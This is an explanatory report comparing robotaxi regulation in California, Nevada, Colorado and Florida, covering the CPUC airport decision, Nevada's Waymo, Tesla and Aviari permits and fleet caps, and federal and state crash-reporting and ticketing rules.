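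Local control of driverless cars is still disputed in California. In autumn 2026 ride-hail workers and local officials asked the CPUC to let local leaders regulate the cars, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that transportation officials in San Diego called for more local control in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. From 2028 a new state law, SB 1246, will allow local penalties when robotaxis obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The law does not give local governments the power to approve a service before it starts.

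California's longer process did not make Waymo open in San Diego later than in Denver or Tampa. Waymo had already run paid driverless services in California for three years and knew the procedure. A new company would first have to get its own DMV permit, complete at least 30 days of driving on California roads and win a vote of the commissioners, so the process could matter much more to a competitor than to Waymo.

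### New permit rules in 2026

Staff referred San Diego's objections to rulemaking R.25-08-013, which the CPUC opened in August 2025. On 4 September 2026, three days after Waymo opened in San Diego, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026). It dealt with how permits are administered, not with local control or competition with taxis. A proposed decision has no legal effect until the commissioners approve it, and they could not vote before 8 October.

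The commissioners have since voted 5–0 to drop the CPUC's approval step for robotaxi service at airports, according to *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026). A company still needs the right robotaxi permit and the airport's consent. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese portal Sina, says the vote took place in December and that the company must also notify the CPUC by email. Neither is a strong source for the details of a legal decision, but they agree on the main change.

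That change goes further than Baker's proposal, which would have lifted the CPUC's ban on driverless pilot services at airports but set conditions. Staff would have had to confirm in writing that a company had submitted everything required before its driverless service could start at an airport. For its first airport, a company would also have had to update its passenger safety plan. Waymo argued in January that airports were best placed to manage robotaxis on their own property, and the final vote was apparently closer to that position.

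In January, Waymo listed five California airports it had permission to serve, including those in San Francisco and San José. San Diego's airport was not on the list, and Waymo would still need its consent under the new rule.

It is less certain that the commissioners adopted the rest of Baker's proposal unchanged. Its other main provisions on permits were:

- **New service areas:** Companies with driverless deployment authority would still need a Tier 2 advice letter to expand, so another expansion like San Diego's would follow the same procedure.
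- **New vehicles:** A company would have to update its passenger safety plan and its plan for notifying passengers before using a new type of vehicle. For paid driverless service, this would require a Tier 2 letter.
- **Public maps:** Companies in the driverless pilot program would have to disclose where, when and in what conditions their cars could drive, as those in driverless deployment already did. Waymo considered this unnecessary because the DMV already published the information.
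- **Suspended permits:** If the DMV suspended and later reinstated a company's permit, CPUC staff could restore its passenger authority after the company showed that it had fixed the problem. Staff could send difficult cases to the commissioners.
- **Exemptions:** Staff could approve certain routine exemptions without a commission vote, and companies would not have to renew them every year. A vehicle without mirrors or windshield wipers would not need an exemption from inspecting them if no state or federal law required that equipment.

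The proposal left rides by unaccompanied children for a later decision. Waymo wanted the CPUC to lift its ban on these rides, with companies describing the necessary safety measures in their passenger safety plans.

The California DMV adopted new regulations in 2026, after approving Waymo's expansion to San Diego. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* quoted the department as saying that some provisions took effect immediately and others would follow over the coming months. The rules added enforcement powers and allowed companies to seek permits for heavy trucks, which California had previously excluded.

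Truck developers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can deploy. They may need up to 500,000 test miles and must submit a safety case for their vehicles, according to TTNews' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against driverless heavy trucks in 2023, arguing that the DMV already had enough authority to regulate them.

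## Nevada's permit for paid rides in Las Vegas

On 20 August 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) approved Waymo's application to sell driverless rides in Las Vegas, 73 days after Waymo applied. Waymo opened to the public on 14 September. The NTA reviewed Waymo's ride business, including its fares, insurance, inspections and app. It did not assess how well the cars drive, and it rejected an attempt by taxi companies to make it do so.

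### From application to public rides

Waymo filed its application on 8 June, and the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) opened docket 26-06007. The public notice followed on 16 June, according to the NTA's *2026 Public Notices* (2026), and protests were due by 16 July. The NTA held a general session on 9 July, a week before that deadline, and its next one was on 20 August, so much of the wait was due to scheduling. Aviari Services, a subsidiary of Uber, filed on 10 July and received approval at the same August session, 41 days later.

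The NTA's regulations are in the Nevada Administrative Code under *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies*. An applicant must describe its service, fares, managers and technology, and supply an insurance policy that names the NTA as an additional insured. The NTA may, but need not, hold a hearing on whether the applicant meets the requirements.

Chapter 706B of the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies*, requires the NTA to issue a permit within 30 days once it has a complete application and has determined that the applicant qualifies. Under the chapter, the NTA cannot reject a qualified company because Las Vegas already has enough cars for hire.

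The day after the vote, the Nevada Department of Business and Industry announced that the commissioners had unanimously approved the applications of Waymo, Tesla and Aviari. Waymo still could not start paid rides. A proposed order published with the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) made Waymo's permit depend on several conditions. Once staff had verified that Waymo met them, Deputy Commissioner Todd Park could issue the permit, numbered AVNC 003, without another vote.

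No readily available public record shows the day Park issued the permit. Park most likely issued it in the 25 days between the vote and 14 September, because Waymo could not begin the service until it had met the conditions. The date matters because the 12-month period for Waymo's fleet limit runs from the permit, not the vote.

### The taxi companies' challenge

On the last day for protests, a group of taxi companies that included Nevada Yellow Cab asked to join the case as a party. Together they ran more than 1,000 of the roughly 3,530 taxis authorized in Clark County. Waymo was asking for 1,000 robotaxis and Tesla for 5,000. The companies argued that Nevada had limited the number of taxis for decades to keep the market stable, so it would be unfair to authorize 6,000 robotaxis without hearing from the taxi industry.

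The companies also questioned Waymo's readiness for Las Vegas, where closed lanes and large crowds are common. They pointed to a recall of nearly 3,900 Waymo cars after some drove into closed highway work zones, and to cars that got stuck in crowds in San Francisco over the July 4 weekend.

The companies also complained about secrecy. They had requested Waymo's application on 30 June and received a heavily redacted copy on 14 July, two days before the deadline. Among other things, Waymo had blacked out where it intended to operate.

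Waymo replied on 23 July that the companies had used the wrong procedure. Under the rules for robotaxi permits, an outsider must first file a protest and can ask to become a party only if the NTA holds a hearing. Waymo added that the rules already protect taxis, for example by generally requiring on-call robotaxis to stay at least 50 feet from taxi stands. It also said it was not in "the same on-demand taxi market" as the companies. That is hard to accept, because a visitor leaving a casino could take either a taxi or a Waymo for the same trip.

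The NTA's chairman, Vaughn Hartung, rejected the companies' request on 28 July. He agreed with Waymo about the procedure but also considered the filing on its merits, as if it were a protest. Chapter 706B bars the NTA from applying Nevada's general law on passenger carriers to robotaxi companies, so Hartung concluded that he could not consider the limit on taxis or the NTA's usual duty to foster sound economic conditions in the industry.

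He also found that an applicant's past safety record is not a criterion for the permit. The NTA can require vehicle inspections before a car enters service and can penalize a permit holder afterward, but a recall is not grounds for refusing the permit. Hartung had reviewed the full application a day earlier and found the redactions justified.

The taxi companies also asked to join Aviari's case, this time filing a protest with their request. Hartung rejected both the next day, 14 August. He wrote that Nevada law gives the DMV, not the NTA, authority over driving technology. The DMV relies on the company's own certification, so neither agency had to decide whether a robotaxi company's record was good enough for it to operate on the Strip.

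Hartung followed the statute closely, and the taxi companies' real dispute was with the legislature that wrote it in 2017. Their complaint about the redactions was stronger, because to get a hearing they had to identify something missing or inaccurate in the application, which is hard when parts of it are blacked out.

### Conditions of the approval

The proposed order allowed Waymo to carry passengers within Clark County and within its operational design domain. Before receiving the permit, Waymo had to:

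- submit an affidavit and an annual inspection report for each vehicle
- file the rates it would charge
- tell the NTA when its customer app was ready, so that staff could check features such as fare disclosure, receipts and complaint handling
- report any material change in its finances or its ability to run the service
- pay any outstanding fees

Aviari's proposed order also required proof of insurance. Waymo's did not, probably because Waymo had already submitted a satisfactory policy with its application.

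The state's announcement added two conditions to those in the proposed order. Each company must give first responders in its service area a 24-hour emergency contact. It must also get the NTA's approval before changing its operational design domain, operating parameters or geofence, the boundary the software keeps the cars within.

The emergency contact is the best available clue to what the commissioners cared about at the session, because the announcement attributes it specifically to them. They may have added it that day. The readily available accounts do not include their questions to the companies. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla gets Nevada approval for up to 5,000 Robotaxis*, reported that the session lasted four hours, but the agenda had more than 70 items, many about tow trucks and limousines, so the robotaxi applications may have taken up only a small part of it.

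The 120-day deadline also differs between the two documents. According to the announcement, a company must start operating within 120 days of receiving its permit. The proposed order gave Waymo 120 days from the order to meet the conditions, after which Park could dismiss the application. Both deadlines may apply, one after the other. Waymo met both easily, but the difference could matter to a slower company. If the NTA issued its orders on the day of the vote, the conditions were due by 18 December 2026, and a company that received its permit on 18 December would have until mid-April 2027 to begin service.

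### How the NTA set the fleet limits

| | Tesla | Waymo | Aviari (Uber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | 5 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 13 July 2026 |
| Vehicles requested | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Vehicles approved for the first 12 months | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scheduled application fee | $300,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Each company got the number it had asked for. The fee comes to $60 per vehicle at the top of each bracket up to 7,000 vehicles, so a company in effect chooses its limit and pays accordingly. Under the Nevada Administrative Code's *Issuance of permit*, the NTA must note any limit on the permit. There is no sign that the agency calculated how many robotaxis Las Vegas could absorb, and after Hartung's orders it probably could not have refused a larger fleet on those grounds.

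Together, the three limits allow up to 7,000 vehicles, about twice the number of authorized taxis. Waymo started with a few dozen cars and could grow many times larger before reaching its own limit. The approval made a bigger immediate difference to Tesla. Alvarez reported that an earlier interim order had allowed Tesla only 10 vehicles, in a corridor along the Strip.

It is unclear whether the cap on Waymo's fleet continues after the first year. Waymo's proposed order set the cap at 1,000 vehicles without mentioning a 12-month limit, but the state's announcement applies it only to the first 12 months. If the announcement is right, the cap could lapse in late summer 2027 unless the NTA sets a new one.

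Reports of where Tesla may operate also conflict. Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service* relayed a claim by Tesla investor Sawyer Merritt that Tesla could expand across Nevada after notifying the NTA. The state's announcement limits all three companies to Clark County, and Tesla's application named only that county, so the claim is probably wrong or at least leaves out a further approval.

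### Can the NTA control where the cars drive?

Waymo's first service area was much smaller than Clark County. Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* that it centered on the Strip. Herger described it as running from Boulder Junction to Sahara Avenue, and from the outskirts of Spring Valley to Winchester. Waymo needs the NTA's consent to operate outside the area the agency approved. The size of that area is unclear because Waymo kept its intended territory confidential, and it may be much larger than the first service area.

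This condition may conflict with state law. Section 706B.080 prohibits NTA regulations that conflict with chapter 482A, the state's law on driverless cars, or that "regulate any matter described in" it. That chapter defines the operational design domain and makes the Nevada DMV the only agency that may regulate the technology. On a strict reading, the NTA therefore may not regulate the domain.

One possible defense, though a weak one, is that section 706B.080 restricts only "regulations", meaning general rules, and a condition attached to one company's approval is not a general rule. The restriction would have little effect if the NTA could avoid it by putting the same condition in every permit.

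A better argument is that a service boundary is a normal part of licensing passenger transport. The August agenda included several limousine companies whose trips would have to start or end in Clark County, a condition unrelated to limousine technology. Chapter 706B also gives the NTA general power to regulate robotaxi companies, which would mean little if the agency could not limit where they sold rides.

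This argument works well for the geofence but less well for the rest of the domain, which also covers weather, speeds and types of road. If Waymo wanted to start carrying passengers in heavy rain and the NTA refused because it doubted the sensors could handle it, the agency would be judging driving technology. Waymo could then cite Hartung's August order, in which he wrote that this was the DMV's job.

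The safest reading is that the NTA has the power to approve where and when Waymo sells rides, but not to decide whether the cars can drive safely there. The companies had little reason to contest the condition in August because they had just received everything they asked for. A dispute is more likely if the NTA refuses a change.

The condition makes Nevada's rules somewhat more like California's, but no Nevada agency is clearly required to assess whether the cars are safe enough for a new area.

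### Fares, access and other passenger rules

Chapter 706B lets Waymo set its own ordinary fares. Taxi companies say that regulation fixes their fares in Las Vegas. Waymo must publish its rates and explain how it calculates fares on its website or in its app, and it must offer passengers an estimate before they get in. The NTA may set a maximum fare during a declared emergency, which could limit prices during an evacuation, but the chapter does not mention a cap for times of high demand such as New Year's Eve.

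The company must accept only electronic payment, not cash. This suits driverless cars, which have no one to collect cash, but it excludes people who cannot pay electronically. After the ride, the company must send a receipt showing the start and end points, the time, the distance and an itemized fare.

The chapter bars a company from taking a longer route than necessary unless the passenger asks for it, and defines "longer" as any route that costs more than the cheapest one. The rule has a large exception for anything consistent with the car's operational design domain or technological capabilities. For example, a Waymo that is not designed to use a certain freeway may take a slower and more expensive route on city streets.

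The rules on wheelchair access are weak. A company must let passengers indicate that they need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, but it does not have to own any. If it can't provide one, it only has to direct the passenger to another service that can, "if available". It may not charge people with physical disabilities extra because of their disability.

Each company must also adopt a policy against discrimination based on national origin, religion, age, disability, sex, race, color, sexual orientation, and gender identity or expression. With no driver to refuse a passenger, discrimination would more likely come from how the company draws its service area or which accounts it blocks.

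Passengers must also receive the license plate number before boarding, which is useful outside a casino where several identical cars are waiting. The company must have a complaint system that is open during business hours and display the NTA's contact details on its website or in its app. The company may not disclose passengers' personal information unless the law requires it, the passenger agrees, or the company needs to enforce its terms of use.

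A company must inspect every car before using it to carry passengers, and at least once a year after that. The inspection must ensure that the car works properly and safely under chapter 482A and federal law. The company can do it itself or hire someone else. The NTA receives the company's affidavit and report for each car, but no independent opinion. The Nevada DMV's certificate, by contrast, covers a whole make, model and year.

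### Insurance of $1.5 million per crash

The chapter requires at least $1.5 million of insurance per crash for deaths, injuries and damage to other people's property. Florida's equivalent liability minimum is $1 million.

Nevada's higher insurance figure applies for less of the day than Florida's. The insurance must cover crashes while the car is "providing transportation services", which the chapter defines as the time from when the company accepts a ride request until the last passenger gets out. This includes a Waymo's drive to the pickup, but not the time it spends driving around empty while waiting for a request, when only Nevada's much lower minimum for ordinary motorists would apply. Florida's requirement covers that waiting time too.

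If a company bought only the legal minimum of insurance, a pedestrian's protection would depend on whether the car that hit them had a ride booked, which the pedestrian could not know. Waymo may well insure its cars for the full amount all the time.

### Local governments and the airport

Nevada preempts local rules on paid robotaxi service as well as on driving technology. Section 706B.290 bars local governments from taxing a permitted robotaxi company or its cars, charging them special fees or requiring a local operating permit. Any other local requirement must apply generally to everyone who drives a motor vehicle in the area. For instance, Las Vegas could close a street to all cars during a parade but could not close it only to robotaxis.

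Local governments may still require an ordinary business license and charge the usual fee for it. The license must work as it does for other businesses, so a city could not use it to limit Waymo's fleet or charge for each trip.

Airports have much more freedom. An airport may require a robotaxi company to get a permit, pay a fee and meet "any other requirement" to operate there. Unlike Florida's law, Nevada's does not require the fee to match what similar services pay. Harry Reid International Airport could therefore charge Waymo more than it charges Uber, or restrict it to a distant pickup area, without breaching section 706B.290.

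Clark County governs most of the Strip but can't charge Waymo a special fee or refuse it permission to operate there. It can do both at Harry Reid International Airport, which it runs through its Department of Aviation. The NTA included the airport in the territory it approved for all three companies, subject to the department's consent.

Waymo's application also covered Henderson Executive Airport, a smaller airport south of Las Vegas. The state's announcement does not mention it, but the exception in section 706B.290 applies to any airport, so Henderson's operator could also impose its own terms. Harry Reid is much more valuable to Waymo because many visitors' first trip in Las Vegas is from the terminal to a hotel on the Strip.

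## What operators must report after crashes and at regular intervals

In all four cities, the best public record of robotaxi crashes comes from a federal order. California also collects regular data on the cars and the service, while Florida requires little more than a call to the police. Nevada collects crash reports only for a company's first year of service and keeps them confidential. Colorado's rule for paid robotaxi rides is known only from a secondhand news report.

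### The federal crash order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that make or operate automated driving systems to report crashes. The current version of the requirement, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names and serves with the order, and there were 106 of them in May 2026.

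A company must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was. The company has five calendar days from learning of a crash that involves any of the following:

- a death
- a person's transport to a hospital for treatment
- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user"
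- an air bag deployment
- a vehicle that needs towing

It does not matter whether the injured person was in the robotaxi or which vehicle needed towing. The company must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. It must report a crash that causes less damage only if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

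The order covers crashes that a vehicle contributed to or allegedly contributed to, so Waymo may have to file a report if one of its cars brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide without touching it. The deadline runs from when the company learns of an alleged crash, including through a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts.

Under the order, Waymo generally doesn't have to report a crash in which another driver taps a stationary Waymo and does $800 of damage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that such "fender bender" reports were less likely to give the agency useful information. The agency also declined to require reports of near misses. Waymo therefore doesn't have to file a federal crash report when one of its cars blocks a trolley for 20 minutes without a collision, the kind of incident that most worried San Diego's transit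 agency.

NHTSA publishes the reports on its website and updates them monthly. Companies can ask it to withhold the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. The information about the domain would be especially useful in Florida and Colorado, where companies choose the domain themselves. NHTSA cannot give the withheld information to state governments either, so officials in those states may see no more than the public does.

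The data are also poorly suited to comparing companies. NHTSA does not collect total mileage under the order, so a company with many reported crashes may just drive more. The Colorado Sun reported that crashes involving automated driving systems averaged about 120 a month in the first four months of 2026, up from 85 a month in 2025. Without mileage, readers cannot tell from that increase whether the cars became more dangerous. The June 2025 amendments also narrowed the reporting criteria partway through the period being compared.

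In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged while it works on turning it into a permanent regulation. The agency wants consistent federal requirements to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules, and it encourages states that keep their own reporting rules to align them with the federal ones. For now, companies must comply with both federal and state requirements.

### What "30 seconds" means, and how many crashes Colorado had

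The shortest deadline NHTSA sets for operators to report a crash is five days. The Colorado Sun misread the rule in August 2026 when it wrote that operators must report crashes "within 30 seconds". The 30 seconds determine which crashes a company must report.

A minor crash in Denver in June 2026 shows why the order also covers automated systems that were engaged shortly before a crash. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a third-party copy of the federal record, a Waymo driving itself along Columbine Street began to pull over to the curb, switched to manual control during the maneuver, and collided with an SUV at 3 mph. The record lists the automated system as not engaged, although it had been driving moments earlier. If the order covered only systems engaged at the moment of impact, a company would not have to report a crash that followed a badly timed handover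 to a human.

The Colorado Sun also gave two different crash counts. In July it found three reports from Colorado in the federal data. In August it found one incident in Denver in the past year, a January collision in a construction zone. A human driver had turned off the automated system and was moving the Waymo closer to the curb when it hit a parked pickup truck.

The two counts can both be right because the July figure covers the whole state with no stated time limit, while the August figure covers one city over one year. Federal reporting began in 2021, so the statewide count could include collisions involving the driverless shuttles that ran in Golden in 2021 and 2022. This is a guess, because the article did not identify the three crashes.

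Neither figure is a complete count of Waymo's crashes in Denver. The August article does not include the June collision. Waymo's report on it was probably due in mid-July, and the newspaper may have used data that NHTSA published before adding that report.

The total can also change with how NHTSA sorts the data. Its charts now classify crashes by the type of system reported as engaged, whereas NHTSA used to count vehicles equipped with an automated driving system. A crash with a human in control at impact, like both of these Denver collisions, could appear in the underlying data but not in a chart. Earlier versions of the order also required more than one company to report the same crash, so counting reports could overstate the number of crashes.

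Federal records contain at least two Waymo crashes in Denver in the first half of 2026. But Denver police called a collision on 27 August the first reported one involving a Waymo in the city, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). The police may have meant the first reported to them. The August collision was also the first in Denver involving an empty car that was driving itself.

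### Nevada: one year of confidential crash reports

Nevada divides crash reporting between two agencies. Under chapter 482A, a company testing an autonomous vehicle must tell the Nevada DMV within 10 business days about any crash that causes an injury or more than $750 of estimated property damage. This rule applies only to testing, so it does not cover Waymo's paid service.

Once a company carries passengers under a permit, it reports crashes to the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) instead. Chapter 706B of the Nevada Revised Statutes requires one report on the company's first six months of operation, due within seven months of the permit, and another on its first 12 months, due within 13 months of the permit. The chapter requires no further crash reports, even if the company's fleet has grown.

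Waymo received its permit between the NTA's vote on 20 August 2026 and the start of service on 14 September. The deadline for its first report therefore falls between 20 March and 14 April 2027, and the deadline for its second between 20 September and 14 October 2027. The deadlines run from the permit, but the reporting periods run from the start of operations, so a company that began operating four months after getting its permit would have to file its first report before its first six months of operation were over.

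In both reports, the company gives little more than the number of crashes, the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries or deaths, and the same three figures for property damage. The company doesn't have to describe where a crash happened, what caused it or what the car did. The NTA uses the figures to judge whether the required $1.5 million of insurance is enough.

The figures may come too early even for that purpose. A serious injury claim can take years to settle, so the second report could include a crash from the eleventh month but not most of the money eventually paid for it.

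The companies' reports are not public, and the NTA may not share them outside its own staff. The Nevada DMV therefore does not get these crash reports from the commercial service, even though it is the only state agency with authority over the driving technology. The NTA's chairman found in August that the NTA has no such authority.

The NTA must report to the legislature by 1 December each year on whether the insurance minimum is sufficient, and must include the companies' figures in aggregated form. In odd-numbered years the report goes to the Legislative Commission, and in even-numbered years to the director of the Legislative Counsel Bureau, who passes it on to the legislature. The report due on 1 December 2026 came too early to include Waymo's figures. It may include Zoox's, if Zoox's crash-reporting schedule began with the interim permit it received in June 2025. If Zoox was the only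 company that had reported, aggregation would do little to hide its figures.

For at least three years, Waymo must also keep records of trips, vehicle inspections, complaints, and crashes and other incidents reported to it. The NTA can inspect these records only when it needs them to investigate a complaint, and it cannot demand proprietary information.

The company must also file a separate report by 15 May each year on its Nevada business during the previous calendar year. Someone authorized by the company must sign it under oath. If the NTA notifies the company that something is missing, the company has 15 days from receiving the notice to supply it. Waymo's first report is due on 15 May 2027 and should cover its paid service since September. Unlike the sections on crashes and company records, the section on this report has no confidentiality clause, so the public would have a better chance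 of getting a copy, though Waymo might still object that parts are trade secrets.

The Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) requires crash information much sooner from the taxi companies it regulates outside Clark County. The Nevada Taxicab Authority, a separate agency, regulates taxis in Las Vegas. Under a regulation reproduced in Justia's *Section 706.3749*, a taxi company regulated by the NTA must notify it within 24 hours of learning of an accident or on the next business day, whichever is sooner. The company must also make the taxi available for inspection within three business days of putting it back in service. Chapter 706B prevents the NTA from applying this rule to Waymo.

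### Colorado: a reported rule without a published text

According to Hoodline, the Colorado PUC planned in March 2026 to require a report within 30 days of any robotaxi crash that caused bodily injury or more than $5,000 of property damage. The article is secondhand and describes a plan from six months before Waymo opened. No readily available PUC rule or order confirms that the requirement took effect.

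The Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC)'s *Rules Regulating Transportation by Motor Vehicle* define a driver as a person who drives for a carrier, so they fit robotaxis poorly and do not settle what Waymo must report after a crash. The PUC could have made crash reporting a condition of Waymo's permit. Such a condition should be compatible with the 2017 act because it would not regulate how the car drives.

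The regular reports Waymo must file with the Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC) may also depend on its permit. The PUC requires one type of annual report from "fully regulated" carriers, which include traditional taxi companies, but it defines "large-market taxicab service" as a separate category. If Waymo holds a large-market permit, as seems possible in Denver, it would not have to file that report, though another annual PUC report covers taxis more broadly.

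Colorado's ordinary crash law applies whether or not a car carries paying passengers. The driver must notify local police of a crash that causes death, injury or property damage, according to the compliance company J. J. Keller. It is less clear who must do this when there is no human driver. The State Patrol told The Colorado Sun that Colorado law does not count operating companies as "drivers". Waymo or the other motorist would presumably call the police anyway.

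The state's only regular report on driverless cars is the yearly report on testing that its transportation department, not the companies, sends to legislators. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, makes it due by 1 September. Waymo opened to the public in Denver on that date in 2026, so next year's report on testing could leave out the city's largest driverless fleet.

### Florida: call the police

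Florida has no special crash report for robotaxi companies. Its ordinary rule requires a driver to notify the police immediately if a crash injures someone or causes at least $500 of apparent damage. Under the 2019 act, a fully autonomous vehicle meets this duty if its owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly contacts a law enforcement agency, or if the car alerts one itself. In Tampa, a call from Waymo's support staff would be enough.

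Florida learns about Waymo's crashes in much the same way as other crashes. If police investigate and write a crash report, a copy goes to the state's Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles. These reports are generally confidential for 60 days, although the people involved and their insurers can get them sooner.

Florida's driverless-car laws do not require periodic reports on crashes, mileage or breakdowns. Under the ride-hailing law, companies must keep records of individual rides for at least a year but do not have to send them to the state regularly. To learn how driverless cars perform in the state, officials rely mainly on police reports, the federal data and whatever the companies volunteer.

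### California: reports to two agencies

California's testing rules have long required autonomous vehicle companies to report to the California DMV, within 10 days, any collision that causes property damage, injury or death. The DMV publishes these reports, and in late 2025 Government Technology reported that there had been at least 888 since 2019. Companies testing with the DMV's permission also had to report each year how many disengagements they had, meaning times when a human took over from the system or the system gave up control.

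Disengagement reports are of little use for driverless cars, which have no one in the front seat to take over. In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing these reports with data on system failures, hard braking and immobilized cars, and extending regular reporting to commercial fleets. It adopted its new regulations in 2026 but is introducing them in stages, so the reports Waymo must file in December depend on which provisions have taken effect by then. The data on immobilized cars would fill a gap in the federal order, which does not cover a robotaxi that blocks a street without hitting anything.

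The second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), collects quarterly data on passenger service. According to these reports, companies averaged fewer than 10,000 driverless miles per three-month period before December 2022, then drove more than 138,000 in the next period and more than 672,000 in a later summer quarter. The federal data lack mileage, which is needed to put crash counts in context.

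The CPUC can also ask for more information after a particular event. Waymo's filing on the San Francisco power outage gave a much fuller account of what went wrong than a list of collisions could have. The CPUC publishes the quarterly reports, but companies can ask it to keep some information confidential.

### The same crash in four cities

Suppose that on Thursday, 10 December 2026, a driverless Waymo with a paying passenger stops at a red light and another car hits it from behind. The passenger has a sore neck but does not go to a hospital. Both cars can drive away, no air bags deploy, and repairs will cost $6,000.

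The federal duty is the same in every city. Waymo must report the crash to NHTSA by 15 January 2027, because the damage exceeds $1,000 but the crash meets none of the five-day criteria. If an ambulance had taken the passenger to a hospital and Waymo had learned of it that day, the deadline would be 15 December. The state duties differ:

- **Las Vegas:** Waymo notifies the police because someone is hurt. It does not file a testing crash report with the Nevada DMV, since a paid ride is not a test. It includes the crash in both of its confidential reports to the NTA in 2027.
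- **Denver:** The police should hear about the crash, although the legal duty falls on a "driver". If the PUC's reported rule is in force, Waymo must also report to the commission by 9 January. Both the injury and the damage would trigger that duty.
- **Tampa:** Waymo or the car itself alerts the police. No state agency requires a separate report from the company.
- **San Diego:** Waymo notifies the police and includes the trip in its next quarterly data for the CPUC. It must also give the California DMV whatever crash report the new rules require of commercial fleets. If the car were on a test, the older rule would set a deadline of 20 December.

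Now suppose the Waymo is empty and has not accepted a ride request, nobody is hurt, and the damage is still $6,000. The federal deadline remains 15 January because the order applies whether or not the car is carrying anyone.

The biggest change is in Las Vegas, where Waymo would leave this crash out of both NTA reports because the Nevada Revised Statutes define "transportation services" as starting when the company accepts a ride request. Waymo would still have to keep a record of the crash for three years, as it must for any reported crash involving one of its fully autonomous vehicles, but the NTA could inspect that record only if necessary to investigate a complaint. Nevada's ordinary crash laws would still apply, but the state would receive no robotaxi-specific report.

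In Denver, the damage alone would exceed the PUC's reported threshold, but it is unclear whether the rule would cover a car between rides, because the PUC regulates passenger service. In Tampa, the damage is high enough to require notifying the police even without an injury. In San Diego, Waymo would no longer have a passenger trip to include in its CPUC data, but any DMV duty based on property damage would remain.

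The August crash in Denver was similar to the second example. A driver on West 8th Avenue hit a stopped car and pushed it into an empty Waymo. Westword reported that the two human drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason, while the company said its car had yielded to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver who started the collision and found no sign that the Waymo had caused it.

A federal report on such a crash would include Waymo's account of why its car stopped, but the company could ask NHTSA to withhold part of it from the public. The PUC did not expect to begin oversight until Waymo carried passengers, so its planned reporting rule probably did not apply yet.

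The table lists the main duties as of December 2026, leaving out most ordinary crash reports by motorists and police.

| Report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, serious crash | Death, hospital transport, vulnerable road user struck, air bag or tow | 5 calendar days after notice | NHTSA | Yes, with some details withheld |
| Federal, lesser crash | Damage over $1,000, and some cheaper crashes | 15th of the following month | NHTSA | Yes, with some details withheld |
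| Nevada, testing crash | Injury or damage over $750 | 10 business days | Nevada DMV | Unclear |
| Nevada, crashes during rides | First 6 and first 12 months of operation | 7 and 13 months after the permit | NTA | No; only aggregated figures go to the legislature |
| Nevada, business report | Each calendar year | 15 May | NTA | No specific confidentiality rule |
| Colorado, passenger service | Injury or damage over $5,000 (reported, unconfirmed) | 30 days | Colorado PUC | Unclear |
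| Florida, any crash | Injury or apparent damage of at least $500 | Promptly | Police | Police report generally available after 60 days |
| California, testing crash | Any property damage, injury or death | 10 days | California DMV | Yes |
| California, 2026 rules | System failures, hard braking and immobilized cars, as proposed in 2025 | Being phased in | California DMV | Unclear |
| California, passenger service | Each quarter of service | Quarterly | CPUC | Yes, with some details withheld |

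## Traffic tickets, fines and suspensions

In Colorado, a state trooper can pull over an empty Waymo but cannot ticket anyone for how it drove. Nevada and Florida treat the automated driving system as the driver but don't make clear who pays the fine when it breaks a rule. In California, the company receives a notice but no fine. The four states also differ in whether they can shut down a service. California can suspend or restrict a company's permit to drive, while Florida doesn't issue one.

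### Colorado: a traffic stop without a ticket

Colorado State Patrol spokesperson Sherri Mendez told The Colorado Sun in August 2026 that the patrol had never ticketed a highly autonomous vehicle and would not be able to. She said Colorado law does not include operating companies as "drivers", so a trooper would have nobody to cite. Troopers can still make the car stop. Waymo says it designed its cars to recognize police lights and sirens and pull over.

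A passenger cannot realistically substitute for the missing driver, because Waymo does not let riders sit in the driver's seat and the Ojai resists anyone who grabs the wheel.

The rule is different when a human is driving. The Colorado State Patrol's March 2026 notice, *Colorado requires drivers to be responsible*, warned motorists that officers would still cite them for violations while automated features were engaged. That applies to people using driver assistance in their own cars, and probably also to a Waymo specialist behind the wheel during a test. Once Waymo removed the specialists from its Denver cars, troopers had no one in the car to cite.

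The gap exists because the 2017 act requires a Waymo to stop at a red light but does not make anyone responsible for the fine if the car runs it.

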